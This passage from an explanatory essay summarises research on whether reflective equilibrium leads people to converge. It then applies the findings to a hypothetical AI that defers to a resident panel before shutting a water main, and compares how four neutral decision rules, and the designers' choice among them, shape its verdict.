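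In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the person accepts five sentences. One principle implies three of them and contradicts a fourth, and a rival principle does equally well with a different three. The two principles are inconsistent with each other, so there are two equally good end points, and the program chooses between them at random. The result can also depend on the weights of the three aims, and Beisbart and colleagues mention leaving those weights to the person's discretion as one option.

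Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran this model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two random starting views for each. Of the 26,000 runs, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, meaning the best available score and a perfect match between principles and accepted sentences. About 77% of those had only one possible end point. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting view had a single end point, the two end points were the same in only 648 (about 27%).

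The process still brought people closer together, raising the share of pairs with logically compatible views from 7% to 31%. In a separate test, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and ran the model from every possible starting view. In the typical set, 870 starting views reached a full equilibrium, and they led to only 22 different end points. But in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted at some end point and rejected at another. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views but not just any view.

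Those results come from toy problems with seven sentences and people who never speak to each other. Talking might help. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, modelled a community and found it surprisingly difficult for its members to converge on a small number of equilibria, even when each member was guaranteed to reach one.

For the water panel, this suggests that several verdicts may be possible before any forecast is involved. The blind verdict of 0.55 is a chance taken over panels that differ in their residents, starting opinions and perhaps order of argument. One panel could say yes and another no without either making an error in reasoning. The forecast then adds a second source of multiple verdicts.

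### A thumb on the scales

Some alignment researchers think that any procedure meant to find a unique answer to what people want is biased toward some answers, because people's preferences about how to resolve their conflicts are also in conflict. They don't find this alarming. They think many of the answers are good, and that it is enough to build a process that people trust by their own standards.

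Critics reply that such trust depends on understanding the process. People have some idea of what happens when humans deliberate for a very long time, but much less of what would happen if a series of language models did so, with each deciding how to train the next. The water company faces a version of this problem if it simulates its panel.

The opposing view is that a neutral rule, fixed in advance, is principled enough. Heitzig wants to stop the AI from choosing, and his least range can do that without being the uniquely right answer. Many elections settle ties by drawing lots, though nobody claims that this picks the better candidate. People accept the method because they agreed to it beforehand and nobody can manipulate it.

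The two views conflict less than they appear to. Designers do influence the verdict, because they have to choose among neutral rules, and the neutral rules in the table select different verdicts. But a fixed rule can prevent manipulation without finding the right verdict. The remaining worry is how much power the choice of rule gives the designers.

On the deferential panel it is possible to measure that power for rules that start from the blind verdict. The AI shuts the main if the blind verdict is above:

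- 0.5, under the nearest stable verdict
- 0.6, under repeated forecasting
- 0.67, if it acts on the blind verdict itself
- 0.75, under the nearest self-consistent verdict

When the blind verdict is below 0.5, the AI asks under all four rules, and when it is above 0.75, the AI shuts the main under all four. The designers' choice of rule therefore matters only between 0.5 and 0.75. If most panels had blind verdicts near 0.2 or 0.9, the company could adopt any of the four rules and seldom get complaints about its choice.

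However, opinion is probably divided on most questions put to a panel, and many of those will fall in the middle. Designers who expected this could choose the nearest stable verdict because it gives the AI more permissions, and defend it as the rule that stays closest to public opinion. The company could make this harder by publishing, with each decision, what the AI would have done under the other rules. For a blind verdict of 0.55, residents would see that the AI would have shut the main under only one of the four rules.
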